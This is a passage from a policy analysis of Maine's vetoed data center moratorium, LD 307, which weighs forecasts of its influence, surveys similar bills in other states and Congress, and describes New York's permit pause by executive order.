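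Capacity called LD 307 "a working model" and "a template other States are ready to use", and wrote that legislators in a dozen states had been watching closely. No agency had ever applied the bill, however, so it was not a working model. Capacity also gave no example of a drafter who planned to copy it, and the legislators it mentioned already had bills of their own. The article's more defensible point was that opponents of data centers, who had mostly fought in town halls, now knew that they could win a majority in a state legislature.

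Reuters presented Maine as a test case for other states, which the veto ruled out because the pause never took effect.

### Doubts about contagion

The best-known skeptical forecast came from Capstone, an investment advisory and research firm. Its analysts wrote that the vote was "unlikely to have a contagion effect" outside the Northeast. They reasoned that high power prices in the region had long deterred the companies that build hyperscale data centers. Progressive Review's *New data centers* (2026), a blog post of April 15, repeated the quotation second-hand in an item credited to the Bangor Daily News. The same item included a warning that Maine "may not be a bellwether".

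Capstone leaves a step unstated. High prices keep large developers away, so a northeastern legislature that passes a pause gives up few existing jobs and little tax revenue, and fewer companies have reason to oppose it. In a state such as Virginia, the industry already employs people, pays local taxes and has lobbyists. On this reading, Maine passed its bill because the losses and opposition were small, and legislators elsewhere would face much more of both if they copied it.

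That is plausible, but heavy development creates opponents as well as defenders. Some of the pause bills came from Virginia, Georgia and other states where people had seen large data centers go up, while Maine's legislators were acting largely on reports from elsewhere. A big industry can make a moratorium harder or easier to pass, depending on which group has more influence in the legislature, and Capstone expected the developers to have more.

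Capstone's point about prices may also have been going out of date. Arjun Krishnaswami, who studies data center energy use at the Federation of American Scientists, told Mother Jones that technology companies "are not very sensitive to the price of electricity" and care more about how quickly they can build. Sachs told Bloomberg Government that developers might choose Maine because its power, though expensive by national standards, tends to be cheaper than elsewhere in New England. She also mentioned the cool climate and local permitting that was "not always strong". If they are right, high prices would deter fewer data centers from the Northeast than in the past, and a pause there would block more projects.

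Capstone's forecast also left open the possibility that Maine's vote would affect legislation in New York, Vermont or New Hampshire, all of which were considering moratoriums. A moratorium in one of those states would therefore not contradict the forecast.

Maryland's association of counties was skeptical for a different reason. *Maine Looks Toward Data Center Ban Citing Rising Energy Costs* (2026), published on April 21 on the association's blog, Conduit Street, suggested that an outright ban might not be practical in Maryland because neighboring states would take the projects. This competition discourages states from copying Maine. The argument would weaken if the neighbors paused too, so a moratorium in one state could make it easier to pass one next door, though Maine's vote would do little to reassure a Maryland legislator.

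TechInsights expected the moratorium to have little effect on national data center growth but still called it a precedent that others might follow. The prediction of little effect is easy to accept, because Maine had only about ten data centers in April, none of them hyperscale, according to Inside Climate News. It put national data center demand at more than 50,000 MW, and the 82 MW site planned in Jay would have added less than 0.2% to that. Investors also seemed largely unworried about the wider backlash. Axios' *These states don't want data centers in their backyards* (2026) reported on April 5, when Maine's bill was already expected to pass, that investment was still accelerating.

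### The argument that Maine was "closed for business"

The Data Center Coalition, whose members include technology companies and developers, made the main industry case against the bill. Dan Diorio, its vice president of state policy, said a statewide moratorium would "send a signal that Maine is closed for business". In a statement to Bloomberg Government, he argued that the pause would discourage investment and shift well-paid jobs and tax revenue to neighboring states, and that rural and industrial areas hoping for new growth would lose the most.

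The industry's supporters told the Associated Press that the damage would last longer than the pause. They said Maine would go without a data center that could attract other businesses. Local builders and labor unions would also miss the chance to learn how to construct these buildings, which could leave them behind workers in other states. Diorio claimed more broadly that every industry would learn from the vote that Maine might ban it if it became unpopular.

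Patrick Woodcock, president of the Maine State Chamber of Commerce, made a similar case in a letter urging Mills to veto the bill, which he wrote "would make Maine an outlier" and weaken its ability to compete. He told The Daily Yonder that refusing to exempt existing proposals would scare developers away from places that needed their money. He also argued that data centers could pay for new nuclear power, which Mills and the other New England governors had agreed in March to explore.

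All of this rests on a prediction about how companies would respond, and in these remarks neither Diorio nor Woodcock named a company that had already changed its plans because of the vote. The prediction about data center developers is fairly convincing. The developers in Jay and Sanford had said a pause would effectively kill their projects. Krishnaswami's point about speed, which he made while criticizing the industry, also supports Diorio's argument, since a company that will pay extra for electricity to open sooner is unlikely to wait 18 months for permission to apply.

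Not every developer planned to leave, though. Herb Zien, vice chair of LiquidCool Solutions, told The Daily Yonder that his company's project at Loring could go ahead within the 20 MW limit. Tony Buxton, a lawyer for the Sanford proposal, said there would be data centers "someplace, no matter what Maine does". His remark supports the view that projects would move, but not that they would move to neighboring states. The other New England states also had high electricity prices, and if Capstone was right about those prices, much of the investment Maine turned away would have gone far south or west.

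The claim about every other industry is much weaker. LD 307 covered one kind of building, had a fixed end date, and ordered a study of the problems it was meant to address, so it gave a paper company or a shipyard little reason to think it might be next. Diorio had better grounds for calling the measure a "blanket" ban, since the legislature had refused to exempt any project, but he left out that it was temporary.

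The veto changed the signal that the coalition's argument is about. By the end of April, a developer looking at Maine would have seen that the legislature was willing to stop large projects but the governor was willing to protect one of them.

### What law firms told developers

Law firms read the vote as a warning to their clients. Before the veto, the environmental law firm Beveridge & Diamond wrote in *Maine Could Ban New Data Centers* that Mills "may well veto the bill" because she had often been careful about economic development. The firm also pointed to the bill's lack of an exemption for Jay. Mills vetoed the bill within days, so this was one of the few forecasts that could be checked that soon.

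It also wrote that the measure had "lessons for the rest of the country" whether or not it survived. It advised developers to watch for moratoriums and check how each one measures a project, because some use power demand, as Maine's did, and others use floor area. This advice is cautious, since a developer can reasonably watch for a risk without expecting it to materialize.

McGuireWoods was much bolder on May 1, a week after the veto. In *Maine's Near-Miss on Data Center Moratorium Is Wake-Up Call to Industry* (2026), the firm said the bill gave legislators in Virginia, Illinois and New York "a concrete legislative template" and called it a "proven legislative vehicle". It told developers that regulatory risk starts when legislators show they are willing to act, before any governor signs. It expected more temporary bans in the largest markets through 2026 and 2027, along with tighter grid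 connection rules, cuts to incentives, and requirements to disclose and pay more.

The claim about a template is harder to defend. The firm's own list shows that legislators in other states had already chosen different designs. Vermont's bill applied above 100 MW and would have lasted until July 2030. Virginia's would have held up final local approvals until the grid connection backlog cleared or until July 2028. Anyone who wanted to copy Maine's bill after April 24 had an obvious reason to add the kind of exemption that Mills had asked for. And the template was "proven" only in the sense that it had won a majority in a Democratic legislature, in a state with hardly any data center industry to oppose it.

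Legislators may also find it easier to vote for a bill when they suspect the governor will veto it. Members knew of Mills's objection before the final vote, so some could have supported the moratorium without expecting it to take effect. The roll calls can't show how many did. Sachs and her allies plainly wanted the law, but the bill's passage may not mean that a majority of legislators did.

McGuireWoods's own list also weakens its claim of a decisive shift in legislatures. The list covers eleven states besides Maine. One of them, Oregon, had adopted a one-year halt on a property tax break, which does not stop construction. The other ten had proposals to pause approvals or construction, but those had failed or stalled in seven states and were still in committee in South Carolina, Vermont and Minnesota. The firm argued that the number of bills mattered more than their fate. That is reasonable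 advice for a company deciding whether to hire lobbyists, but it's a poor basis for expecting moratoriums to become law. The firm also had a commercial interest in the subject, and it ended the piece by inviting developers to contact it.

*Vetoed, Not Dead*, from Thompson Hine, another law firm, took much the same view after the veto, saying that similar legislation was "advancing in jurisdictions across the country". Construction Dive, a trade publication, reported after the failed override that no other state's bill had reached a governor's desk, so bills elsewhere had not advanced very far. But Thompson Hine was right that Mills had not rejected the policy, since she agreed that a moratorium was warranted and objected to a missing exemption.

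The Uptime Institute, which researches data center operations, put less weight on that distinction. In *US data center critics pivot from moratoria to regulations* (May 6, 2026), it treated the veto as another failure for moratorium bills and said opponents were turning to narrower rules. Legislators had introduced hundreds of targeted bills in more than 25 states. The institute expected few to pass, but those that had recently succeeded in Oregon, Texas and Arizona addressed issues such as electricity costs, operating restrictions and taxes.

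McGuireWoods and the Uptime Institute both expected more regulation of costs and incentives, so they disagreed less than their headlines suggest. They differed on whether that regulation would include statewide pauses. McGuireWoods listed so many kinds of restriction that almost any new law would fit its forecast, which makes the forecast hard to refute. Its prediction of more temporary bans is the part that concerns Maine.

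The trade association and the law firms also had different reasons for describing Maine as they did. Diorio and Woodcock wanted a veto, so it suited them to present Maine as a lone state harming itself. That argument would have been weaker if many states had passed pauses, because Maine's neighbors would have been less able to take its projects. A law firm advising developers has more to offer them if any state might pass a pause next.

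### The forecasts restated as tests

Most of these forecasts had no deadline, and several used vague words such as "follow". The table gives each one a result to check and a deadline of the end of 2027, because that is as far ahead as McGuireWoods looked. "Northeast" means the Census Bureau's nine-state region, which includes New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania but not Maryland or Virginia.

| Forecaster | Sense of precedent | What would support the forecast | What would count against it |
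|---|---|---|---|
| Mother Jones, headline | Cause | Another legislature passes a statewide pause, and members who changed their votes cite Maine | No other legislature passes one, or those that do already had the votes |
| Elmo, in Inside Climate News | None needed; similar local conditions | Illinois or Minnesota restricts data centers, and most states that do so are under Democratic control | Neither state acts, or Republican-controlled states act first |
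| Basu, in Baxtel | Signal | At least five other states adopt a moratorium, a low bar for "many" | Fewer than five do |
| Capacity | Model text | A later bill repeats distinctive wording from LD 307 that has no other source | Later bills share only the subject or the 20 MW threshold |
| Capstone, in Progressive Review | Denies cause outside the Northeast | No legislature outside the region passes a pause because of Maine | One does, and its supporters credit Maine's vote |
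| TechInsights | Signal | Other states pass pauses while national construction keeps growing | No state follows, or growth slows because of Maine |
| Diorio, in Bloomberg Government | Signal | Developers cite the vote when they drop Maine, and build in neighboring states | Developers keep proposing large sites in Maine, or leave for unrelated reasons |
| McGuireWoods | Model text and signal | Virginia, Illinois or New York enacts a temporary ban, with wording taken from Maine's bill if the template claim is right | None of the three enacts one, or the text owes nothing to Maine |
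| Uptime Institute | Doubts the signal | States enact more laws on costs, taxes and operations than statewide pauses | Pauses become the more common kind of law |

Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) reported in July that Governor Hochul was the first governor to impose a statewide pause on data centers, and that her use of executive authority rather than legislation could become a "playbook" for other governors. Her order could support a forecast that more states would restrict data centers, but it would be evidence that legislators were copying Maine's bill only if the order's text, or the legislation she was still negotiating, borrowed from LD 307.

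## Moratorium bills in other statehouses and in Congress

By March 9, 2026, lawmakers in at least twelve other states had filed bills to pause data center construction. Maine's vote came in April, so it cannot have prompted these bills. It could still have helped one of them pass, but by mid-June, when most legislatures had finished their sessions, only New York's bill had passed.

### What "about a dozen states" meant

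Counts of states with moratorium bills varied by source and date. The bipartisan National Conference of State Legislatures listed six on February 10 in a presentation for Vermont's legislature. *State Responses to Data Center Growth* (Miller, 2026) named Georgia, New York, Oklahoma, South Dakota, Vermont and Virginia. In early March, States Newsroom reported a Good Jobs First count of 11, which added Maryland, Michigan, New Hampshire, South Carolina and Wisconsin. Some of the increase may have come from trackers finding older bills. Maryland's bill, for example, was HB 120, a low number that suggests a delegate filed it early in the session.

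MultiState, a firm that follows legislation, found 14 bills in 11 states in mid-March. Some states had several bills, including Georgia, which had at least two in the House and one in the Senate. The North Carolina Clean Energy Technology Center, a university center that tracks energy policy, put the count at 13 in mid-April. In May, *New data center legislation roundup, April 2026*, by S&P Global analysts Thompson and Richesin (2026), gave a total of only nine.

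The Rockefeller Institute (2026), a public policy research center in New York, listed 14 states as of June 8, including Maine. ION Analytics' *Data center moratorium threats, incentive pullbacks, energy costs* (2026) also listed 14 as of June 14, but it included Missouri and North Carolina instead of Virginia and Pennsylvania. Missouri's bill would have applied only to St. Louis.

By July, NCSL's total was 15 states, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council's memo *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026), which names only 14 of them. The memo lists Delaware but omits Michigan, where legislators had filed a pause bill by early March. Combining all these lists gives 17 states.

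Most trackers of moratorium bills add a state when a legislator files a bill and leave it on the list after the bill dies. The Rockefeller Institute still listed Georgia's bill as "Introduced" two months after the state's session ended. By the time Maine's legislature passed LD 307 on April 14, the bills in Georgia and South Dakota were dead and a Virginia committee had postponed that state's bill until 2027. That left at most nine of the twelve other states still considering a pause.

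Pause bills were also a small share of the data center bills legislators proposed. The North Dakota memo cites a MultiState count of more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026. The 14 pause bills the firm found in March equal less than 5% of that count.

### The bills and their outcomes

The table covers the 14 states on the Rockefeller Institute's list, in order of filing. Where the exact filing date is unclear, "by" precedes the date of the first published count that included the state. D and R indicate the lead sponsor's party, where known.

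| State and bill | Filed in 2026 | Size covered | Length of pause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont S.205 | Early January | 100 MW, AI only | To July 2030 | Did not pass |
| Virginia HB 1515 (D) | January 23 | 1 MW | To July 2028, or until the grid backlog clears | Committee put it off to 2027 |
| Georgia HB 1059 (D) | January 28 | Any | To December 2028 | Died April 2 |
| Oklahoma SB 1488 (R) | February 2 | 100 MW | To November 2029 | Died May 14 |
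| New York S 9144 (D) | By February 10 | 20 MW | Three years, later cut to one | Legislature passed a one-year version June 4 |
| South Dakota SB 232 | By February 10 | 50 MW | To June 30, 2027 | Committee tabled it in February |
| Maryland HB 120 | By March 6 | Any | Until the state sets rules on power supply | Died without a floor vote |
| Michigan HB 5594 and 5595 | By March 6 | Any | To April 2027 | In committee in June |
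| New Hampshire HB 1265 | By March 6 | Any | One year | Died without a floor vote |
| South Carolina H 5286 and H 5526 | First by March 6 | 5 MW in H 5526 | Until the state adopts an oversight framework | In committee in June |
| Wisconsin SB 1061 and AB 1099 | By March 6 | 100 MW | Until certain conditions are met | Died without a floor vote |
| Minnesota SF 4298 (D) | March 9 | 100 MW | Until a year after a state report | Died without a floor vote |
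| Maine LD 307 (D) | Pause text March 20 | 20 MW | To November 1, 2027 | Governor vetoed it April 24 |
| Pennsylvania HB 2533 | By June 8 | 25 MW | Three years | Pending in July |

These bills varied widely in scope. Virginia's 1 MW threshold would have covered ordinary commercial data centers, while the 100 MW thresholds in Oklahoma and Minnesota would have exempted most of them. According to the Rockefeller Institute, Wisconsin's bill would have stopped data centers already operating.

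Most of the bills died in committee. According to ION Analytics, those in Georgia, Maryland, Minnesota, New Hampshire, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Wisconsin died without a floor vote. In Michigan, Governor Gretchen Whitmer, a Democrat, had said she opposed any effort to block data centers, so she would probably have vetoed any bill that passed.

### Georgia and Virginia

Georgia's HB 1059 would have stopped new data centers while a state commission studied their effects. Derrick Jackson, a Democrat, filed the bill on January 28, and it died when the session ended on April 2, according to BillTrack50's *Data Center Impact Assessment and Development Moratorium Act of 2026* (2026). An Associated Press story in Newsday (2026) reported that legislators "never seriously considered" a moratorium.

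They argued instead about who should pay for new power plants and lines, and about tax breaks that would cost state and local governments nearly $3 billion in a year. One Republican senator, Chuck Hufstetler, joined Democrats in pushing for stronger protection for ratepayers, but the chamber's Republican leaders blocked them by abruptly adjourning for the day. The Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) reported that none of the bills supported by consumer advocates passed both chambers. Since the legislature would not pass these milder measures, it was very unlikely to stop construction.

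Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said that Georgia's proposed cuts to tax breaks would have "signaled that Georgia is closed for business", the phrase her colleague Dan Diorio used about Maine's pause. If the coalition makes the same prediction about losing a tax break as about losing the right to build, the prediction doesn't help much in judging how much harm Maine's bill would have done.

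Virginia had more at stake than any other state, with 643 data centers, according to a Pew Research Center figure cited in Urwin's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers* (2026). Delegate Irene Shin, a Democrat, filed HB 1515 on January 23. The bill would have let localities continue processing applications but barred them from giving final approval to a rezoning, special permit or site plan for a new data center, according to the summary in VPAP's *Local approval of data centers; temporary moratorium* (2026).

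The pause in Shin's bill could have ended before July 2028 if utilities had cleared their backlog of data centers waiting for service, a design that suits Virginia. The Virginia Conservation Network, an environmental coalition supporting the bill, opened its *HB1515 Talking Points* (2026) with the contracts that the utility Dominion Energy already held with data centers. Maine had no such backlog, so a pause copied from Shin's bill would have ended there almost at once.

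The House Rules Committee took two weeks to postpone the bill until 2027. The committee acted by voice vote, according to FastDemocracy's *Local approval of data centers; temporary moratorium* (2026), so there is no record of how each member voted. Stateside lists the bill among the year's failures, but the bill carries over into the next session. Unless legislators change the end date, a pause passed in 2027 would last little more than a year.

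Both outcomes fit Capstone's view that a large industry makes a pause harder to pass. Georgia's and Virginia's legislatures had dealt with their bills before Maine's final vote, so the outcomes do not show that either state refused to follow Maine.

### Oklahoma's Republican bill

Kendal Sacchieri, a Republican in a state her party dominates, filed Oklahoma's SB 1488, which would have halted construction of data centers of 100 MW or more until November 1, 2029. In the meantime, the Corporation Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, would have studied data centers' effects on water, electricity rates and property values and recommended where to put them. Sacchieri said that the state was allowing data centers "anywhere and everywhere" without considering the long-term effects. Several Democrats in Maine made the same argument.

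The bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on February 3, with the Appropriations Committee to follow, but did not advance. BillTrack50's *SB1488* (2026) lists it as having died on May 14. Three days earlier, the governor had approved a law requiring data centers of 75 MW or more to pay the full cost of serving them. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2026) called the pause the most notable of Oklahoma's failed data center proposals that year. Legislators there evidently shared some of Sacchieri's concerns but chose to charge developers more rather than pause their projects.

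### Vermont chose regulation, and the governor vetoed that too

Maine's vote was most likely to have an effect in Vermont, a small northeastern state with little data center industry, where the legislature was still in session at the end of May. A group of senators had introduced S.205 in early January. The bill would have required the Public Utility Commission to report by January 15, 2027. Legislators would then have had about three and a half years to write permanent rules before the pause ended, compared with nine months under Maine's bill.

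Vermont lawmakers instead passed H.727, sponsored by Representative Laura Sibilia, which set rules for building and running large data centers but did not impose a moratorium. It passed the Senate 26 to 3 and the House on a nearly unanimous voice vote, according to the Conservation Law Foundation's *Vermont Legislature Passes One of the Nation’s Strongest Data Center Laws* (2026). ION Analytics mistakenly counts H.727 as a second moratorium that a governor vetoed, when Maine's was the only one.

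Governor Phil Scott, a Republican, vetoed H.727 on May 28. In his veto letter, printed in Vermont Business Magazine's *Scott vetoes data center bill H.727*, he argued that the state's land-use, environmental and utility laws already gave officials enough power to prevent harm. Steven Foster had made a similar argument in Maine's House. Scott also warned of an "unacceptable precedent" for semiconductor plants and other manufacturers that need a lot of electricity. His version of the industry's warning is more plausible than Diorio's claim that every business in Maine should worry, since it at least concerns companies that have something in common with data centers.

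The next day the House voted 83 to 52 to override, seven votes short of two-thirds. All 52 Republicans present supported the governor. Many members were absent, so the original margin was a poor guide to whether the bill could survive a veto. The governor had rejected regulation as unnecessary and would almost certainly have rejected a four-year pause too, which may be one reason legislators didn't send him one.

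### Minnesota, Illinois and the building unions

In April, Anthony Elmo of Good Jobs First named Minnesota and Illinois as states to watch. Neither had paused data center construction by early December, and building or labor unions in both states were among those opposing new restrictions.

Jen McEwen, a Democratic state senator from Duluth, announced Minnesota's proposed pause at a rally in February and filed SF 4298 on March 9. The bill would have stopped state and local permits until a year after the utility commission reported on several scenarios for data center growth. McEwen said committee leaders denied her requests for a hearing, according to Thompson and Richesin. The legislature adjourned in May without passing any new restrictions. Even a bipartisan ban on nondisclosure agreements failed after business groups opposed it.

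Meta was already building a large data center in Rosemount, and developers had proposed more than a dozen others. Tom Dicklich, who leads the state's building trades council, said workers there were very happy with their conditions. He argued in MPR News' *At Minnesota Capitol, pushback from unions, industry halted new regulations* (2026) that companies were "going to build them somewhere" and that Minnesota had good labor standards. He also wanted to see how a 2025 law worked first. The law extended a tax break for data centers but required large ones to pay the full cost of their electricity.

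Dicklich's second point is the stronger one. Maine had no rules for data centers, so its legislators could say they needed time to write some. Minnesota had passed rules a year earlier, so McEwen had to argue that they were too weak, which is a less persuasive reason to stop construction. Her supporters did have examples, including a rule that required developers to consider water-saving cooling but not to use it.

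Illinois is not on any of the lists of states with moratorium bills. Its legislators spent the year on the POWER Act, which would have allowed large data centers that met strict water and energy standards. At the end of May, the sponsors conceded that it would not pass that spring (Hytrek, 2026). The Miami Herald reported that technology companies and labor unions celebrated after defeating several data center bills.

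Governor JB Pritzker then announced a two-year pause on new state tax incentives for data centers, starting July 1. Developers can still build, although some reports call the pause a moratorium. Pritzker asked legislators to pass broader rules in the fall, but those talks had broken down by December 2, according to *Data center inaction* (Doughterty, 2026). Senator Ram Villivalam, one of the POWER Act's sponsors, was also carrying a narrower bill that environmental advocates called "skinny". *Negotiations Over Illinois Data Center Regulations Stall* (Gopal, 2026) described the January session, before the new legislature takes office, as the last chance to pass the POWER Act.

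Democrats depend more than Republicans on unions, whose members build data centers. This complicates Elmo's expectation that restrictions would come mainly from states under Democratic control. Maine's unions welcomed the veto, but they had far less data center work to defend in April, which probably made it easier for Democrats there to vote for a pause.

### Bills filed or advanced after Maine's vote

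The fairest test of Maine's influence is in states where legislators could still act after April 14. Nine states on at least one of the lists met that condition: Delaware, Michigan, Minnesota, New York, North Carolina, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, South Carolina and Vermont. New York's legislature passed a pause on June 4. The other eight showed few signs of movement, and those are difficult to connect to Maine.

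In Minnesota, Representative Leigh Finke introduced a House version of McEwen's bill, HF 4888, on April 9, the day after the Maine Senate first backed the moratorium. Two more representatives signed on as authors on April 13, another two on April 16 and one on May 5, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *HF 4888* (2026). The bill was already gaining authors before Maine's final vote on April 14, though the two who joined on April 16 could have been reacting to that vote. The bill did not get out of committee.

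Representative Gann became a House author of Oklahoma's bill on April 14, the day Maine's bill passed. Maine's Senate did not vote until that evening, so the bill's passage is unlikely to have prompted Gann's decision, though news of the earlier votes might have influenced it. The Oklahoma bill died a month later.

Some bills may also have been new. Pennsylvania's HB 2533 was on the Rockefeller Institute's list by June, but on February 12 a state senator, Katie Muth, had already announced plans for a three-year pause. The House bill also proposes three years, with a 25 MW threshold and a power for municipalities to prohibit data centers, neither of which is in LD 307. The best candidates for bills that Maine prompted are North Carolina's HB 1189 and Delaware's bill, which do not appear on the named lists from February and March. The only evidence for this is their timing, which is uncertain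 because trackers miss bills.

The other states' bills show little sign of being copied from Maine's. Minnesota's Senate bill defines a data center by reference to the state's own tax law, according to track.mn's *SF4298*. New York's is the only other bill in the table with Maine's 20 MW threshold, and senators there had filed their first version by February 10. Georgia's HB 1059 would have created a special commission to study data centers, somewhat like Maine's proposed council, but Jackson filed it almost two months before Maine's committee reported out its text, so if either bill was based on the other, Maine's was based on Georgia's.

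Sponsors mostly justified their bills by citing conditions in their own states. Jaha Howard, who introduced the Georgia Senate version, cited families' electricity costs. Liz Krueger, a New York senator, said that "massive data centers are gunning for New York". Both bills predated Maine's vote, so their sponsors' silence about Maine proves little. McEwen's comments in June are better evidence. She told MPR News that she would bring her bill back in 2027, citing public demand in Minnesota and the need to study projects before they reached small communities.

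Maine's bill was also not the first to be treated as a model for others. In February the NCSL presentation described its six bills as "2026 legislation mirroring S.205", Vermont's bill, presumably because it was addressing Vermont's legislature. The Southwest Ledger, an Oklahoma newspaper, ran the headline *Oklahoma data center moratorium call copied in New York*, though the story reported only that a New York senator had filed a similar proposal. A bill's local audience easily mistakes resemblance for influence. After April the national press had a good reason to treat Maine's bill as the model, because Maine was the first state where such a bill had passed.

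The 2027 sessions will be a better test of Maine's influence, since drafters will have had months to read LD 307 and Mills's objection to it. New Mexico legislators plan to introduce a moratorium bill (Davis, 2026, *State lawmakers plan data center moratorium bill for 2027 legislative session*). In Washington State, environmental justice advocates called for a construction moratorium in early December, while Governor Bob Ferguson supported tighter regulation (Sundberg, 2026, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*). Drafters in either state could also copy New York, so an exemption for projects with strong local support, of the kind Mills wanted, would be stronger evidence of Maine's influence than another one-year pause.

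### A national moratorium tied to AI laws

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a national pause on March 25, the day before the Maine House first voted on LD 307. Their Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214 in the Senate, would stop the construction of new data centers and upgrades to existing ones across the country until Congress passed laws on AI. According to Thompson and Richesin, those laws would have to:

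- require the government to review AI products for safety and effectiveness before their release
- prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the wealth it generates with the public
- keep AI data centers from raising electricity bills, harming the environment or worsening climate change
- let people approve or reject projects locally
- end taxpayer subsidies and require union labor

The bill would also require the Energy Department to publish details of each AI data center from the time a developer acquires the land, including its financing, wages, and energy and water use, so little would remain for nondisclosure agreements to keep secret. Another provision would ban exports of AI chips to countries without similar safeguards.

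Unlike LD 307, the federal pause has no fixed end date and would last until Congress agreed on several of the most disputed questions in AI policy. By Bommarito's definition, it looks more like an indefinite delay than a moratorium. The union labor requirement might address some of Dicklich's concerns about working conditions, but only after the pause ended.

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez also have a different purpose from state legislators. They would use data centers as leverage to regulate AI itself, whereas state legislators have mostly focused on the large amounts of power and water the buildings use. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that objections to AI as a product motivate some local activists but are "almost entirely absent" from state bills. Even Vermont's S.205, which singled out AI data centers, ordered a study of their effects on the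 state and set no conditions for AI models.

The federal bill has had little success. Thompson and Richesin thought its vague plan suggested "theatrics", and Urwin wrote in April that it had been largely ignored at the national level. By late August, members of Congress had introduced 43 bills related to data centers in the current term, only 14 of which proposed new regulations, and none had become law. Any of the 43 that have not passed when the term ends in January 2027 will lapse.

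President Donald Trump promoted rapid data center expansion in his AI Action Plan and tried to override state AI laws with an executive order in December 2025, according to Urwin. A state pause on building permits is a different kind of law, and an executive order can't repeal it, but Congress could override it by statute. Bernard found congressional Republicans less willing than state Republican lawmakers to support bills addressing the harms of data centers. The main exception was making data centers pay for the power plants and grid equipment they need, an idea the White House has also endorsed in a voluntary pledge.

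## New York's statewide pause

On July 14, 2026, three months after Maine's final vote, New York became the first state to pause large data centers when Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order. Almost six weeks earlier, the legislature had passed a stricter bill, which she had neither signed nor vetoed by early December. Her order applies to data centers of 50 MW or more and holds up only certain state environmental permits, so it is narrower than the phrase "statewide moratorium" suggests.

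### From a three-year bill to a one-year bill

Senator Liz Krueger and Assemblymember Anna Kelles proposed the first version, a three-year pause for data centers of 20 MW or more. Krueger had introduced the Senate bill, S 9144, by February 10, more than five weeks before Maine's energy committee reported out its moratorium text.

The Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC), which issues the state's environmental permits, would have studied data centers' electricity, water and land use, pollution, and electronic waste. JD Supra's *New York Proposes Moratorium On Data Center Permits* adds that the department would have had to take public comments for at least 120 days and hold nine regional hearings. It could not have issued final rules for at least three years after the law took effect, so three years looks like a minimum rather than a limit. The Public Service Commission, which regulates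 utilities, would have had 18 months to report on electricity rates.

Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the bill that passed, the Responsible Data Center Development Act (S10642/A11560), on June 1, and the New Pine Plains Herald names Didi Barrett as its Assembly sponsor. Gonzalez had worked on the subject for over a year. Her earlier *Senate Bill S6394A* (2025), filed that March, would have made data centers disclose their energy use every year and pay a surcharge. The new bill combined a one-year pause with proposals from several colleagues, including one on modernizing the grid.

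Both chambers passed the bill on June 4, in the last hours of the session. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* gives the votes as 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, while TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers* gives the Senate vote as 43 to 17. On either count, the bill won more than the two-thirds of all seats in each chamber that New York requires to override a veto. LD 307 never came close to that in Maine, so New York's legislature was better placed to override Hochul than Maine's was to override Mills, though Vermont's legislators had just found that a large majority can shrink once a governor objects.

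### What the bill would require

For one year after becoming law, the bill would bar DEC from issuing any permit or other approval to a data center with a peak demand of 20 MW or more. Unlike LD 307, it would not bind towns or other state agencies, and it would let developers file applications during the pause.

Most of the bill would outlast the pause. The New York State Senate's *Responsible data center development act* (2026) would require utilities to put large data centers in a separate rate class and recover the whole cost of serving them from that class, including new lines and equipment. Water suppliers would have to do the same. Large data centers would also pay for any rise in the market price of power that they caused. This provision would be difficult to apply because fuel costs and the weather also affect power prices, and the commission would have to work out each year how much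 of a rise data centers caused. Utilities would have until June 2030 to make these changes.

Other rules would apply to data centers well below 20 MW. Those of 5 MW or more would have to get a third of their electricity from renewable sources from 2030, two-thirds from 2035 and 90% from 2040. The requirement does not exempt data centers already running, as Burns (2026) pointed out to their owners in *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation that could impact*. New large data centers would have to fund local improvements, such as heat pumps and solar panels for residents or upgrades to drinking water systems.

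The bill also includes provisions that benefit unions. Developers building sites of 5 MW or more would have to use American iron and steel. They would also have to pay prevailing wages unless they had already signed a labor agreement with a building trades union. Unions had helped defeat restrictions on data centers in Minnesota and Illinois. The New York provisions may have made the bill easier for the state's Democrats to support, though they did not win over every union.

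The bill's timing is its weakest point. The pause would end after 12 months, but DEC would have up to 18 months to finish its environmental report. The department could be issuing permits again six months before it had to publish the study meant to inform them. Maine's LD 307 would have required the study to come first. New York's sponsors cut the pause from three years to one but kept a long study process, with at least 120 days of comment on the draft and hearings in at least five regions.

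### Hochul's order

Before the bill passed, Hochul had said that municipalities should decide about data centers, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*. Environmental groups doubted that she would sign. On July 13, Food & Water Watch (2026) and other organizations asked her in a letter to sign the bill "immediately". The next day she issued Executive Order No. 62 instead of signing it.

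Governor Hochul's office called the bill complex and said it needed more work, according to the Associated Press story *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026), published by ABC News. *Permitting Paused for Data Centers 50 Megawatts and Above* (2026), from the law firm Phillips Lytle, describes the order as the result of talks between the governor and legislators after the bill passed. Hochul was also running for reelection while voters worried about utility costs, and an order let her act immediately without accepting the bill's permanent rules.

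The order directs DEC to set aside applications for "discretionary" permits, which officials can refuse on their own judgment, from applicants seeking to build or expand data centers. Local governments can keep issuing their own permits. *New York State E.O. 62* (ISOC LIVE) summarizes the order section by section. Some accounts confuse the agencies. *New York governor orders first statewide data center moratorium* (Brown, 2026) says the Department of Public Service is withholding the permits, but DEC is doing that, and Public Service is running the main study.

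That study is a generic environmental impact statement, which assesses a whole type of development instead of a single site. According to ISOC LIVE's summary, the hold on permits lasts until the Department of Public Service submits the final version. Hochul said the pause would last "up to one year". The two accounts are consistent if the department finishes by July 2027. If it finishes later, developers and advocates will have reason to dispute whether the pause ended after a year or continues until the study is done.

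| | Passed bill (S10642/A11560) | Executive Order No. 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Size covered | Peak demand of 20 MW or more | Sites that use or could use 50 MW or more |
| Length | One year from becoming law | Until the final environmental statement; Hochul says up to one year |
| Permits covered | All DEC approvals | DEC's discretionary permits |
| Facilities left out | Research sites that public institutions control; manufacturing | Sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care |
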